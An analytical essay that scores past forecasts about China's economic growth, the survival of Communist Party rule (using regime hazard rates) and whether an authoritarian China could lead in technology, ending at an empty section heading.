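By official figures, GDP per person grew by about 5.6% a year from 2013 to 2023, closer to Pritchett and Summers's 5.0% than to the 6.6% that the OECD had forecast for 2011 to 2030. Goldman's 2003 model was almost as accurate for the same decade, projecting total GDP growth of 5.1% a year against an official 6.0%. The two methods were different, but both gave similar and fairly accurate forecasts because they had slowing growth built in.

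Pritchett and Summers argued that fast growth usually ends abruptly, and that China's authoritarian government and the state's power over business made a sharp drop more likely. Official growth instead declined gradually, apart from the pandemic. They also criticized the IMF for overestimating how long fast growth would persist, but its October 2013 forecast that output per person would grow 6.5% a year from 2014 to 2018 was almost exactly right. China's recent growth seems to have predicted the next five years better than the average of other countries did, but that average predicted the next ten years better. Pritchett and Summers's forecast for the second decade has so far been too low, with official growth of 5% in both 2024 and 2025.

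### Whether the official figures are reliable

These scores depend on official statistics, which China's leaders have doubted. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial Party chief, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. Local officials' careers have depended partly on meeting growth targets, so they have had reason to exaggerate growth.

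The national statistics bureau corrects for this, but perhaps not enough. In a 2019 study for the Brookings Institution, Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song re-estimated output from value-added tax records, which are harder to fake. They found that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than reported. An error of that size over eight years would mean China's economy was about 13% smaller than reported, and in the 6% example above it would delay the overtaking by about seven years. Rhodium Group put growth in 2024 at 2.4% to 2.8%, about half the official 5%.

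Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, however, used satellite images of night-time lights and concluded in 2017 that official figures might understate growth. China's economic censuses have also tended to find businesses that the statistics bureau had missed. The 2023 census raised the estimate of that year's GDP by 2.7%.

If growth was one or two percentage points lower than reported, Pritchett and Summers's forecast for 2013 to 2023 was slightly too high instead of slightly too low. It would still be more accurate than any forecast that assumed the boom would continue.

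### Forecasts of a crisis, and a bet

In March 2012 Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University, agreed two bets with The Economist, for whisky or the Chinese spirit baijiu. The terms are in Pettis (2012), in *The Economist sees (and raises)*:

- The Economist bet that China would be the world's largest economy in 2018 at market exchange rates.
- Pettis bet that China's real growth would average 3.5% or less for the rest of the decade.

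Pettis thought China relied too much on investment paid for with debt. To depend more on consumers, it needed household spending to grow much faster than GDP. Assuming consumption grew by 7% to 8% a year, he concluded that GDP could grow by little more than 3%. Faster GDP growth would require a large transfer of wealth from the state to households, which he thought politically unlikely.

He won the bet on size, because China's economy was still far behind that of the United States in 2018, but lost the bet on growth, which officially averaged about 6.5% from 2012 to 2020. Subtracting the 1.7 points in the Brookings study would leave 4.8%, and he would still have lost. He won the first bet more because of the yuan and low inflation than because of the slump he predicted. The CFA Institute noted partway through that growth from 2012 to 2014 closely matched the magazine's assumptions.

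In InvestSMART's *Test time for 12 Chinese predictions*, Pettis rated himself well for predicting that growth might begin to slow in 2012 and that commodity prices would fall as China invested less. He was right that growth would slow, but wrong about how much.

Forecasts of a crisis have fared worse. During the market turmoil of January 2016, Fortune (2016) credited Pettis with foreseeing a Chinese slowdown that might push the world into recession. No world recession followed that year, and China's official growth was 6.8%. In 2021, as the property developer Evergrande ran out of money, commentators expected a "Lehman moment", a failure like the one that set off the 2008 financial crisis. Evergrande defaulted and the property market slumped for years, but there was no general banking panic. The state owns the largest banks and limits how much money people can move abroad, so losses spread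 slowly instead of causing a run.

Around 2018 the historian Niall Ferguson made a more careful bet, wagering $3,000 with the Chinese economist Justin Lin that China's GDP in current dollars would not exceed America's for at least twenty years. Ferguson said in 2021 that he would keep the bet even if the Lehman moment never came. The bet has more than a decade to run, and Ferguson is ahead so far.

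### Has China peaked?

The "peak China" argument is that China's power relative to the United States has peaked and will now decline. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley made this case in *Danger Zone* (2022) and argued that a country in this position is more dangerous. Other supporters stress Party control, which the investor Anne Stevenson-Yang blamed in 2024 for a "dead-end Chinese economy" (Fortune, 2024). China's official growth rate has stayed at about 5% since then, helped by strong exports.

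At market exchange rates, the figures since 2022 support the argument that China has peaked relative to America. Goldman economists writing on VoxEU put China's GDP at close to 80% of America's in 2022. The IMF's 2026 forecast implies about 64% now and 70% in 2031. But most of the fall came from high American inflation, weak prices in China and a weaker yuan. By official figures, China's real output still grew faster than America's every year. If Rhodium's estimate for 2024 is right, however, China grew no faster than America's 2.8% that year and had stopped catching up. The disagreement over peak China is therefore largely about whether China's official statistics are accurate.

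At purchasing power parity (PPP), China's economy has probably not yet peaked relative to America's. The Lowy Institute's *China relative to the US*, based on data from 2021, projected that China's economy would be 135% the size of America's in 2026, which is close to the current figure. It projected that the ratio would level off at 146% in the mid-2030s and slip to 139% by 2050. In 2018 the OECD expected a higher plateau, with China's economy 77% larger than America's in 2040, according to Bloomberg's *World Growth to Decelerate as China Cools, OECD Projection Shows* (2018). The economist Hofman reports in *China as number 3?* (2026) that in the OECD's latest scenarios, India becomes the largest economy by about 2060 and the United States catches up with China again in the 2070s.

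## Forecasts that Communist Party rule would end

Most forecasters who expected the Party to lose power cited slower growth as one reason, but their other reasons differed. Gordon Chang expected foreign competition and bad bank debts to bring the Party down, while Jack Goldstone pointed to population growth and quarrels within the elite. David Shambaugh and Bruce Gilley saw signs of decay in how officials, the rich and the young behaved. Minxin Pei looked at how long other one-party regimes had lasted.

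The forecasts also predicted different events. A regime can outlast its leader, or it can fall to another dictatorship. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, define a regime by its rules about which group supplies the leaders. By that definition, Iran had one regime under two successive shahs and a new one after the clerics took over in 1979. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Predicting Xi Jinping's fall is therefore a much weaker claim than predicting the Party's, and predicting democracy is a stronger claim than either.

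### Competition and bad debts

Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in Shanghai, wrote at the start of *The Coming Collapse of China* that the People's Republic had "five years, perhaps ten, before it falls" (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *China's Coming Collapse?*). He repeated the forecast in *Chang's Reply* in October 2001, two months before China joined the WTO.

Chang expected imports to force inefficient state firms to cut jobs. According to the review *China and the WTO* (2002), he thought the first signs had already appeared. The state firms owed money to four big state banks, which hid how many of their loans had gone bad. He argued that the government could not support the banks for long because it had its own hidden obligations, such as unfunded pensions. He expected new leaders to take over just as unrest grew, and thought the Party might split. Protesters could then organize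 by phone, as Filipinos had done in 2001 when they forced President Joseph Estrada from office. Chang did not think they would need a majority or an organized opposition, since most Chinese merely tolerated the Party and would not rush to defend it.

He was right about the banks and the state firms. *A Coming Collapse or a Regime Effective in Managing Dissent?* (2002), another review in the same Taiwanese journal, credits him with that but finds the predicted collapse unconvincing. His argument failed because the government could afford the rescue. It had moved about 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans off the banks' books by 2000, and at the end of 2003 it put $45 billion of foreign reserves into two of the four banks. As in the later Evergrande crisis, state ownership of the banks and limits on moving money abroad made a run unlikely. WTO membership also helped exports, which created jobs, and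 Hu Jintao succeeded Jiang Zemin without an open split.

Jieh-min Wu (2002), a Taiwanese sociologist, summed up his objection as "no alternative, no collapse". He argued that people with no rival organization to turn to would look after their own interests and put up with some disorder. This was close to the opposite of Chang's view, and it fits the following quarter century better.

When the decade ended, Chang said he had been wrong by only a year. According to a 2015 article in The National, he wrote that the Party would fall in 2012 and added, "Bet on it." He had called the end of the People's Republic inevitable, which can fairly be read as 95% confidence. Each of his two forecasts then has a squared error of 0.90.

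### Population, public money and the army

Goldstone, a sociologist who studies revolutions, based his forecast on a general theory. In a later review, he describes this "demographic-structural model", which he first set out in 1986. According to the model, population growth can simultaneously impoverish ordinary people, leave too few positions for would-be members of the elite, and drain the state's finances. He combined these pressures in a mathematical index to explain the seventeenth-century English Revolution.

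In 1995 he applied similar reasoning to China in *Foreign Policy*. According to a critique by C3S (2023), an Indian research centre, he predicted a terminal crisis in ten to fifteen years, meaning by 2005 or 2010. He argued that farms and state factories could not employ enough of the growing population, that the strain would divide the Party, and that the army was unsure whether its job was to protect the Party or the people. In his account, earlier dynasties had fallen in similar conditions, and Deng Xiaoping's death would set off the crisis. UC Davis' summary of his argument, *Preparing for China's Turmoil*, also lists rising inflation and rural riots against tax collectors as evidence.

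Deng died in February 1997, and no terminal crisis had come by 2010. Goldstone's prediction about employment failed first. According to Pei's 2015 essay in The American Interest, about 270 million rural workers had moved to the cities over three decades, and a worker there produced about four times as much as one on a farm. The state's finances also improved. A tax reform in 1994, the year before Goldstone's article appeared, raised the central government's share of revenue from 22% to 56%. In 2006 the government abolished the agricultural tax that had provoked many of the riots. Goldstone had identified real pressures but underestimated how much the government could do about them.

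He had also urged China to create an independent judiciary and some electoral legitimacy. China did neither, so he can't argue that the Party survived by taking his advice.

Even Goldstone's theory supported less confidence than he expressed. He reports that Peter Turchin, who developed the model further, found that such pressures led to some form of violent breakdown in 75% of past cases. A forecast of 75% in 1995 would have had a squared error of 0.56, which is bad but much better than Chang's.

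### Signs of decay

Shambaugh's forecast drew more attention because of who he was. Two months before it appeared, researchers at a university run by China's foreign ministry had ranked him the second most influential China expert in the United States. Shambaugh (2015), in *The Coming Chinese Crackup*, wrote that the "endgame of Chinese communist rule has now begun". His evidence came in five parts:

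- Rich people were leaving. In a survey of 393 Chinese millionaires and billionaires, 64% were emigrating or planning to.
- Xi had intensified repression, which a secure government would not need to do.
- Loyalists were going through the motions. At a conference on Xi's "China Dream", the Party scholars looked bored, and the Central Party School's bookshop was giving Xi's pamphlets away.
- Corruption was too deeply rooted for Xi's campaign to remove, and the campaign was making enemies.
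- The economic reforms announced in 2013 had stalled.

Most China watchers were sceptical of the essay, according to the Lowy Institute. The institute also published a reply, which pointed out that wealthy Chinese had been moving money and children abroad since the 1980s. Deng's son had studied in the United States. The Party had survived thirty years of this, so more of it was weak evidence that the end was near. The reply also argued that the anti-corruption campaign was popular with ordinary people, whatever officials thought of it.

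Shambaugh's argument about repression is harder to test. He read tight control as a sign of insecurity, but he also told readers to watch for the day when censors and police became lax. In The New York Times' *Q. and A.: David Shambaugh on the Risks to Chinese Communist Rule* (2015), he said that either repression or opening up could bring the Party down, so almost any policy could fit his theory. Lax enforcement would at least be a distinctive sign, but he said in 2015 that he saw none, and nothing like it has appeared since.

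He also used a checklist of 25 factors that Chinese analysts had identified in the Soviet Union before it collapsed. Dunleavy (2015), in *China Expert*, reports his estimate that China had about half of them in 2008 and about 75% by 2015. A reader would need the scores of Vietnam and other communist countries that did not collapse, and the weight of each factor, to interpret these estimates.

Shambaugh's essay gave no date. According to Chen (2015), a columnist for the state-run *China Daily* who was hostile to the essay, Shambaugh told an audience in April 2015 that Communist rule would end in twenty years. Dunleavy reports that at the same talk Shambaugh said he was predicting the Party's "protracted decline" and not China's collapse. The forecast of an end by about 2035 is still open, and the forecast of decline may never have a clear result.

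Parts of Shambaugh's analysis have held up well. He had earlier written about the Party's capacity to adapt, but he changed his mind because the Party had changed course in 2009, after riots in Tibet and Xinjiang. When some experts in 2015 thought Xi's harshness would lead to reform later in his term, Shambaugh wrote "I don't buy it." China had alternated between five or six years of opening and two or three of tightening, which could have suggested that an opening was overdue. He declined to predict one, and the tightening has now lasted seventeen years.

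Gilley forecast in 2004 that a democratic transition would come around 2020 and no later than 2030. In 2019 he wrote that an attempt at one was now as likely as it had been in 1989. He had heard that provincial officials were using an old phrase about relieving guards "when the melons ripen" to mean that Xi should retire in 2022. He also wrote that smaller industrial cities were full of restless young people, and that China had seventeen million more men than women between the ages of twenty and forty. He expected some businessmen to support them, and cited Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had received only a one-year gag order after criticizing Xi's control of the media.

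In 2020, after Ren had criticized Xi again, a court sentenced him to eighteen years in prison for corruption. Xi took his third term in 2022. No transition had occurred by the end of 2020, and Gilley's outer date of 2030 has not yet arrived.

He defended his approach by arguing that forecasting a transition becomes uninteresting once the statistics favour it, so forecasters should think about a shift in the odds before it happens. That is a good reason to study weaknesses early. But a forecaster can give an early warning by putting the probability at 20%, whereas "no later than 2030" implies near certainty.

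### How long one-party regimes last

Pei's argument came closest to a statistical one. In the article that Hot Air reposted in 2013, he noted that the Soviet Communist Party had ruled for 74 years, Taiwan's Nationalists for 73 and Mexico's ruling party for 71. All three had faced a crisis that threatened the system about a decade before they lost power. China's Communists had then ruled for 63 years, so Pei judged the chance of a transition in the next ten to fifteen years "both real and high". That would be about 2023 to 2028. The Diplomat's *The End of CCP Rule and the Collapse of China* (2015) similarly compared the Party with the world's other communist regimes and concluded that it had entered its endgame.

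In 2023 the Party passed the Soviet record for time in power, and North Korea's regime is a year older than China's. The limit on how long such regimes last also depends on when one starts counting. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, date Mexico's regime from 1915, when the revolutionaries took power, rather than from the party's founding. By that count, Mexico's regime lasted 85 years, an age China's would reach in 2034.

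A deeper problem is that all three of Pei's regimes had ended. Suppose five regimes begin in the same year. Three fall after 20, 30 and 40 years, and the other two still rule after 80. The fallen regimes lasted 30 years on average, so someone who studied only those would wrongly expect the other two to have fallen long ago.

### From lifespans to a yearly risk

Hazard rates avoid this mistake because they include the years of surviving regimes too. The hazard rate is the number of endings divided by the total number of regime-years, where each year that a regime holds power is one regime-year. In the invented example, three regimes ended in 20 + 30 + 40 + 80 + 80 = 250 regime-years, so the hazard rate is 1.2% a year.

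*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) counts 300 breakdowns in 5,723 regime-years across all authoritarian regimes since 1900, or 5.2% a year. Geddes and colleagues put the annual rate at about 2% for monarchies and 13% for military regimes.

China's regime is one of twenty since 1900 that Levitsky and Way identify as coming out of a violent social revolution. Of these, 71% lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other authoritarian regimes. Two, in Finland and Hungary, fell within months. By Levitsky and Way's dates, nine of the other eighteen had ended by 2015, over a combined total of about 700 years in power, which is a rate of 1.3% a year. Leaving out China, so that its own survival doesn't influence the estimate, raises the rate to 1.4%.

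If the yearly risk *h* stays the same, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For the 25 years from 2001 to 2026:

| Assumption | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical military regime | 13% | 3% |
| Collapse likely within a decade | 10% | 7% |
| Average authoritarian regime | 5.2% | 26% |
| Typical monarchy | 2% | 60% |
| Typical revolutionary regime, rounded up | 1.5% | 69% |

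The 10% row is a mild version of Chang's forecast, since it implies a 65% chance of collapse within ten years. Someone who in 2001 thought 10% and 1.5% equally plausible should now give 10% about a one in eleven chance, because the Party's survival was almost ten times as likely at 1.5%.

The Party's survival is much weaker evidence for choosing between the lower risks, because it was less than twice as likely to reach 2026 at an annual risk of 1% as at 3%. A low annual risk also doesn't mean the Party will rule permanently. Shambaugh wrote that no party can rule forever, and at 1.5% a year the Party has an even chance of falling within about 46 years.

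The constant rate is a simplification, and Pei might reply that old regimes are more fragile. The data partly support this. By 2015 only four of the revolutionary regimes, those of Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam, had passed their sixtieth year. They spent a combined total of about 46 further years in power and two of them fell, a rate of about 4% a year, compared with about 1% for younger regimes in the group. But two endings are very little evidence, and even at the higher rate China would have had roughly an even chance of getting from its sixtieth year, 2009, to 2026.

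The estimate also depends on which regimes China is grouped with. Levitsky and Way put revolutionary regimes' risk of collapse at barely a fifth of that of ordinary authoritarian regimes. When Lachapelle and colleagues removed the six longest-lived revolutionary regimes, including China's, the others faced about half the ordinary risk. After they also accounted for the type of regime, such as party or military rule, the remaining difference could easily have been chance. A forecaster who distrusts the revolutionary category might therefore use 2% or 3% for China instead of 1.5%.

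### Why the Party survived

The best-known explanation is "authoritarian resilience", a phrase the Columbia political scientist Andrew Nathan used in a 2003 article. He argued that the Party had made itself more stable by adopting rules for succession, promoting officials more on merit, defining institutions' roles more clearly and letting citizens complain through official channels. The orderly handover to Hu fitted this account much better than Chang's.

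Critics thought the institutions were weaker than they looked. Mo (2016), in *China's Future*, called authoritarian resilience an illusion from the start. Pei argued in a 2015 essay that Party leaders had stayed united after 1989 by making decisions collectively, protecting the highest officials' personal safety and sharing the money from growth. In his view, Xi had undone all three by concentrating decisions in his own hands, imprisoning the former security chief Zhou Yongkang for life and frightening officials out of taking their usual share. Pei thought it "a safe bet" that Xi's rivals were waiting to strike back.

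Nathan had always seen the regime as vulnerable. In *China Since Tiananmen* (2009), he wrote that it suffered from weak legitimacy, like other non-democracies, and by 2013 he thought there was a strong consensus that its resilience was nearing its limits. The critics were right about the rules for succession. Gilley notes that in 2016 a scholar wrote that the two-term limit had become "highly institutionalized". Xi abolished it for the presidency two years later.

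The Party stayed in power after losing the rules that were supposed to explain its stability. Either the rules mattered less than Nathan thought, or they matter mainly when a leader has to be replaced, which has not happened since 2012.

Levitsky and Way's explanation depends less on rules. A revolutionary government that attacks powerful interests usually has to fight a war, and if it wins, it has a united elite, loyal security forces and no rival organizations in the country. All the communist regimes that lasted into this century began in violent revolutions. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Albania are exceptions to the theory, since their revolutionary regimes fell. But the theory does explain the lack of an alternative that Jieh-min Wu noticed in 2002.

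The Party's analysts also wrote hundreds of papers on the Soviet collapse. According to Shambaugh, leaders drew opposite lessons from it at different times. From 2000 to 2008 they experimented with elections for local Party secretaries, recruited businesspeople and intellectuals, enforced retirement ages and created mid-career training for 45 million officials. Xi concluded that Moscow had lacked a "real man" to stand up to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader whose reforms preceded the collapse. In 2013 the Party ordered its units to root out support for constitutional democracy, civil society and a free press. The Party survived under both policies, so neither can fully explain its survival.

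In a 2009 article, Nathan thought the most likely transition from Party rule would resemble Tiananmen in 1989, when widespread discontent, a triggering event and a split in the leadership came together. In November 2022, a deadly fire in Urumqi set off protests across the country against Covid lockdowns, and some people in Shanghai called for Xi and the Party to step down. The leadership, which Xi had filled with allies a month earlier, showed no sign of a split. The police broke up the protests, and the government dropped most of the lockdown rules within weeks.

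Growth surely helped too, as China's economy grew roughly tenfold in the quarter-century after Tiananmen. Pei expected public support to weaken once growth slowed, and it may have, but the slowdown hasn't threatened the Party so far. In regressions by Lachapelle and colleagues, when growth is five percentage points slower, a regime's yearly risk of collapse is only about a tenth higher, for example less than 1.7% instead of 1.5%.

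### The argument from the Soviet surprise

Forecasters of collapse answer their critics by pointing out that most experts didn't foresee the fall of the Soviet Union. Shambaugh also cites Eastern Europe in 1989, the uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan from 2003 to 2005, and the Arab Spring of 2011. Gilley notes that specialists considered the Soviet Union a fixture on its seventieth anniversary, in 1987, as most now consider Communist China. In 1984 the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the prospects for regime change in the communist world "virtually nil".

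These cases are a good reason never to put the risk at zero. They are a poor reason to expect a collapse soon. A rare event will surprise most people when it comes, even if they had the odds right, and an analyst who predicted each year that the Soviet regime would last another year was right more than seventy times and wrong once. The surprise also weakens Shambaugh's own method. If experts missed the signs in Moscow, or saw them and misjudged what they meant, then signs of decay in Beijing can't be very reliable evidence either. (Shambaugh writes that the CIA missed the Soviet collapse entirely, which is too harsh, since its analysts warned in April 1991 that hardliners might attempt a coup.)

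Defenders of Chang sometimes compare him with Andrei Amalrik, the Soviet dissident who asked in 1969 whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. Israel National News made the comparison when Chang's first deadline passed, noting that the Soviet Union collapsed within ten years of Amalrik's date. Amalrik's fifteen-year forecast was off by seven years, while Chang's ten-year forecast is already off by fifteen.

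The Soviet case shows how much can depend on one leader's choice. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse*, written just after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, argues that Deng sided with the hardliners in 1989 and had barely enough authority to overcome divisions in the army. It adds that the Soviet system might have survived if Gorbachev had joined the coup plotters. On this account the Chinese Party came close to falling in 1989, but a count of endings leaves out near misses. The true risk may therefore be somewhat higher than 1.5%, at least in years of crisis.

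### Forecasts that are still open

Forecasts of collapse continue to appear. *CCP's impending doom* (kellychang2713, 2026), a blog post, summarizes the views of Peter Zeihan, an American writer on geopolitics. Zeihan thinks China is in its "last decade" and expects a general collapse in the 2020s, because the country is ageing fast, has too much debt, and depends on trade and on imported energy and food.

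Goldstone predicted collapse because China's population was growing, and Zeihan predicts it because the workforce is shrinking. Both trends can cause economic trouble, but Zeihan still has to explain how an ageing society overthrows its government. Japan has aged for decades without an overthrow. Ageing also reduces the number of Gilley's restless young men.

In 2025 there were rumours that Xi had already lost power. China Heritage, a website on Chinese history and culture, describes an influencer who insisted that the former leader Hu Jintao was secretly in charge. Xi was still in charge in late 2026. Even if the influencer had been right, the Party would still have been in power, under Hu.

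Four forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. The table shows how likely the Party's rule is to end by each deadline, counting from the end of 2026, at the 1.5% rate and at the 4% rate of the oldest revolutionary regimes.

| Forecast | Deadline | At 1.5% a year | At 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei, 2013 | 2028 | 3% | 8% |
| Zeihan, 2026 | end of 2029 | 4% | 12% |
| Gilley, 2004 and 2019 | 2030 | 6% | 15% |
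| Shambaugh, 2015 | about 2035 | 13% | 31% |

The figures make Gilley's forecast look better than it should, because he predicted democracy, and more than half of the breakdowns in Geddes and colleagues' data led to another autocracy.

Anyone who gives a much higher chance needs evidence specific to China, and the best candidate is the leadership succession. In 2001 Chang quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that no communist country had solved the problem of succession. China's orderly handovers in 2002 and 2012 seemed to prove him wrong about China, but Xi has since dismantled the arrangements behind them. If he serves a fourth term, he will be 79 when it ends in 2032. A forecaster who shares Chang's worry could put the risk of the Party losing power at 1% in most years and 10% in the year Xi leaves office, which would be specific enough to score.

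## The argument that an authoritarian state could not lead in technology

Forecasters who believed an authoritarian China could not lead in technology mostly expected the Party to stay in power, unlike those who predicted its collapse. They thought the Party would keep censoring, rewarding loyalty and interfering in business, and that a country run that way could copy foreign products but not invent important new ones.

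Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, explained where this view came from in a 2025 interview with The Wire China. South Korea and Taiwan had grown fast under dictators, so scholars had to accept that an authoritarian government could industrialize a poor country. They still expected growth to stall at middle income, when a country can no longer grow by making other people's products more cheaply and has to innovate. "We were deeply pessimistic about China," she said.

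### Four obstacles

The argument rests on four obstacles to invention:

- Censorship. Inventors need to exchange information freely, and a ruler who fears organized opposition restricts it.
- Party control. Officials favour loyal or well-connected people when they hand out grants, posts and contracts, so universities and firms reward the wrong work.
- Weak property rights. People have little reason to invest in an invention that a rival or an official may take from them.
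- Emigration. The most original people move to countries where they can take risks.

A dictator's incentives make these obstacles worse. As Lind summarizes the theory, a dictator depends on a small group of supporters and keeps them happy with private favours. An elected leader has to please millions of voters, which is cheaper to do with schools, roads and other things that also help the economy.

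Each obstacle is a handicap that a large country can make up for with numbers. In 2014 Joe Biden, then vice president, said that China was graduating six to eight times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. If the average Chinese graduate came up with only a quarter as many inventions as an American one, China would still produce one and a half to two times as many. The real advantage was smaller, because China's count of engineers included some car mechanics. The obstacles would set an absolute limit on what China could invent only if some inventions can't happen in a censored society however many people work on them. The sceptics tended to assert this without arguing for it.

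### The king's dilemma

The theory behind the forecast goes back to Samuel Huntington's 1968 book on political order, which discussed traditional monarchies. Lucas (2011) sets out the reasoning in *Is the King's Dilemma Only for Presidents?* A king who wants to modernize his country concentrates power in his own hands, which helps him push reforms through. But modernization creates new social groups that want a share of power, which a system built around one ruler can't give them. The king can become a figurehead, turn against modernization, or try to let people participate while he remains sovereign. In Huntington's view, the last two only postpone reform or revolt.

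Later writers applied this "king's dilemma" to technology. A ruler who keeps tight control gets stagnation, but risks losing power by loosening control to encourage new ideas. The Soviet Union seemed to confirm this when Gorbachev relaxed censorship and the regime fell a few years later.

Huntington's own version of the argument was less absolute. Stratfor quotes a passage in which he says a monarch could try "continuing to modernize but intensify the repression necessary to keep control", which describes China since 2012 rather well.

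The argument that authoritarian rule would limit China's innovation shared a premise with the forecasts that China would liberalize. In 2000 Clinton predicted that innovation and political empowerment would go hand in hand, and he expected China to get both. The sceptics also thought the two went together, but they expected China to stay authoritarian and fail to become innovative.

### What the sceptics claimed

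By 2011 the view that "innovation and autocracy do not mix" was common enough for The Economist to describe it in a column. The scholar Cong Cao thought China faced "premature senility". In May 2014 Biden challenged a class of Air Force graduates to "name me one innovative product" from China, VOA reported. The Diplomat's *Why China Can't Innovate* (2014) argued that Xi praised innovation in the abstract while running a system that discouraged it.

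The best-known statement of this argument is *Why China Can't Innovate* (2014), which Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan wrote for the *Harvard Business Review* after three decades of work in and on China. They did not doubt the abilities of Chinese people, but blamed the political limits on schools, universities and firms. Brookings' *The Ties that Bind* quotes their complaint that state universities leave "too many decisions to too few, too self-important, people". In *Can China Lead in Innovation?* (2014), a reviewer of their book on the same theme enjoyed it but found the conclusions "somewhat impressionistic".

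The Brookings commentary reports that every university department had a Party representative and that Party members made up 30 to 40% of the boards of engineering societies. The writer had seen them end a rambling discussion by remarking that the Party would not be interested. Even so, he thought it difficult to predict whether autocracy would make it easier or harder for China to adopt new technology.

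In *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can't* (2013), Vivek Wadhwa, an American entrepreneur and academic, wrote that innovation comes from people who challenge authority and that "this is not possible in China". Professors, he wrote, got grants through connections and kickbacks. Patent examiners earned more if they approved more patents, and companies that filed patents could cut their income tax from 25% to 15%, so people patented worthless ideas. Start-ups feared that larger firms or the government would steal their work. As evidence that Chinese people could innovate, he said that Chinese students he had taught were as bold as their American classmates and that Chinese immigrants had founded 12% of Silicon Valley's start-ups.

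The most careful use of numbers came from the business scholars Gupta and Wang in *China Can't be A Global Innovation Leader*, written just before the Party's reform meeting of November 2013. China accounted for 14% of the world's research spending but less than 2% of the patents granted by any leading patent office abroad, and foreign companies' subsidiaries held half of those. Japan's share of American patents was 20%. Gupta and Wang concluded that China was spending a great deal on research and getting little from it.

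All these writers hedged more than their titles suggest. Gupta and Wang listed three reforms that might remove the political obstacles to innovation: letting scientists rather than officials allocate research money, exposing state firms to more competition, and protecting inventions better. Wadhwa conceded that Chinese firms were excellent at incremental improvement, supply chains and manufacturing, but wrote that China would "never" fulfil its potential as an innovator while the government remained involved. The government has since become more involved, but his forecast cannot be tested because nobody can measure whether a country has fulfilled its potential.

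Gupta and Wang also surveyed senior executives of large Chinese state firms. Over half thought China would be a bigger economic power than the United States in 2025, but only 13% thought it would have overtaken America at the technological frontier. The doubters were right, since the United States still led in several of the most advanced fields that year. The executives, who were well placed to know the system's faults, were more accurate about technology than about GDP at market exchange rates.

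### Who forecast the opposite

In 2011 Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree of Georgia Tech argued that Chinese firms could prosper by staying close behind the frontier and constantly improving how they made things, and that it was a mistake to equate innovation with breakthrough products.

Tom Standage, digital editor of The Economist, went further in an interview with Mahajan and Tian (2013), *China's innovation ability is massively underrated*. He thought American executives were complacent in assuming that all Chinese technology was stolen. He noted that people had once dismissed the Japanese as copyists, but Japan then took over consumer electronics, and South Korea was doing the same. This comparison gave a better forecast than the theory did. A sceptic could have replied that Japan was a democracy and that South Korea had become one in 1987, before its companies reached the technological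 frontier.

In *Waves of new entrepreneurs will power Chinese innovation*, the consultant Edward Tse answered Biden and the Harvard authors by name. He agreed that China protected intellectual property badly but said this had not stopped innovation. He thought competition among private firms would drive innovation, and added that even the state sector had built a high-speed rail network and the world's fastest supercomputer.

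None of these forecasts gave a probability. CSIS's 2017 debate *China will emerge as a global leader in technology innovation* did set a period, the coming decade. Huang Can of Zhejiang University argued for the proposition, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued against it. The decade ends in 2027, but "a global leader" is vague enough that both could claim to have been right.

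### The record by industry

Lind brings together much of the evidence on China's leading industries in two articles from November 2025, *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations*, published by Chatham House, and *How China achieved innovation without freedom*. *China's Innovative Capacity Is Underestimated*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarizes evidence on biotechnology and aircraft from a 2026 conference.

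| Industry | China's position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | More than 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity | 2025 |
| Commercial drones | One company, DJI, has more than 70% of the world market | 2025 |
| Electric cars and batteries | Chinese firms such as BYD and CATL lead | 2025 |
| All cars | Passed Japan as the largest exporter | 2023 |
| Telecoms equipment | Huawei among the world's leading suppliers | 2025 |
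| Biotechnology | Western drug companies pay billions for Chinese discoveries | 2026 |
| Advanced chips and lithography | Behind, and partly dependent on imports | 2025 |
| Jet engines | Chinese engines replacing Russian ones in the best fighter | 2026 |
| Airliners | "An American plane with Chinese paint" | 2026 |

The upper rows are counterexamples to the claim that Chinese companies could only follow. Wadhwa wrote in November 2013 that Chinese companies did not produce innovations that create new industries. That January, DJI had launched the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone that did much to create the consumer drone market.

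In biotechnology, China dominates the production of active ingredients for everyday medicines, some of which now come only from China. The sceptics allowed for this kind of manufacturing success, but they did not expect Chinese start-ups to develop "first-in-class" drugs, which work in a way no earlier drug does. These are still a minority of the drugs Chinese firms develop, but buyers of Chinese drug candidates include Pfizer, Merck and Eli Lilly, and one 2025 deal was worth $5.6 billion.

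The industries where China lags don't fit the theory very well either. Censorship and Party control apply to battery engineers as much as to engine designers, so they can't easily explain why China leads in batteries and lags in engines. Jet engines, airliners and lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips, all depend on specialized suppliers and decades of accumulated know-how. China also bought engines from Russia, another country with little political freedom.

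Advanced chips are also a poor test, because China's lag partly reflects other countries' policies. Foreign governments have restricted sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China, and the Netherlands has not let ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, sell them there. Philip Wong, a Stanford engineer, told the conference that the controls had backfired, because Chinese equipment makers that once had no customers now had a captive market to learn from. Other speakers thought this might be acceptable if the United States reached certain capabilities first.

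### The stealth fighter that came early

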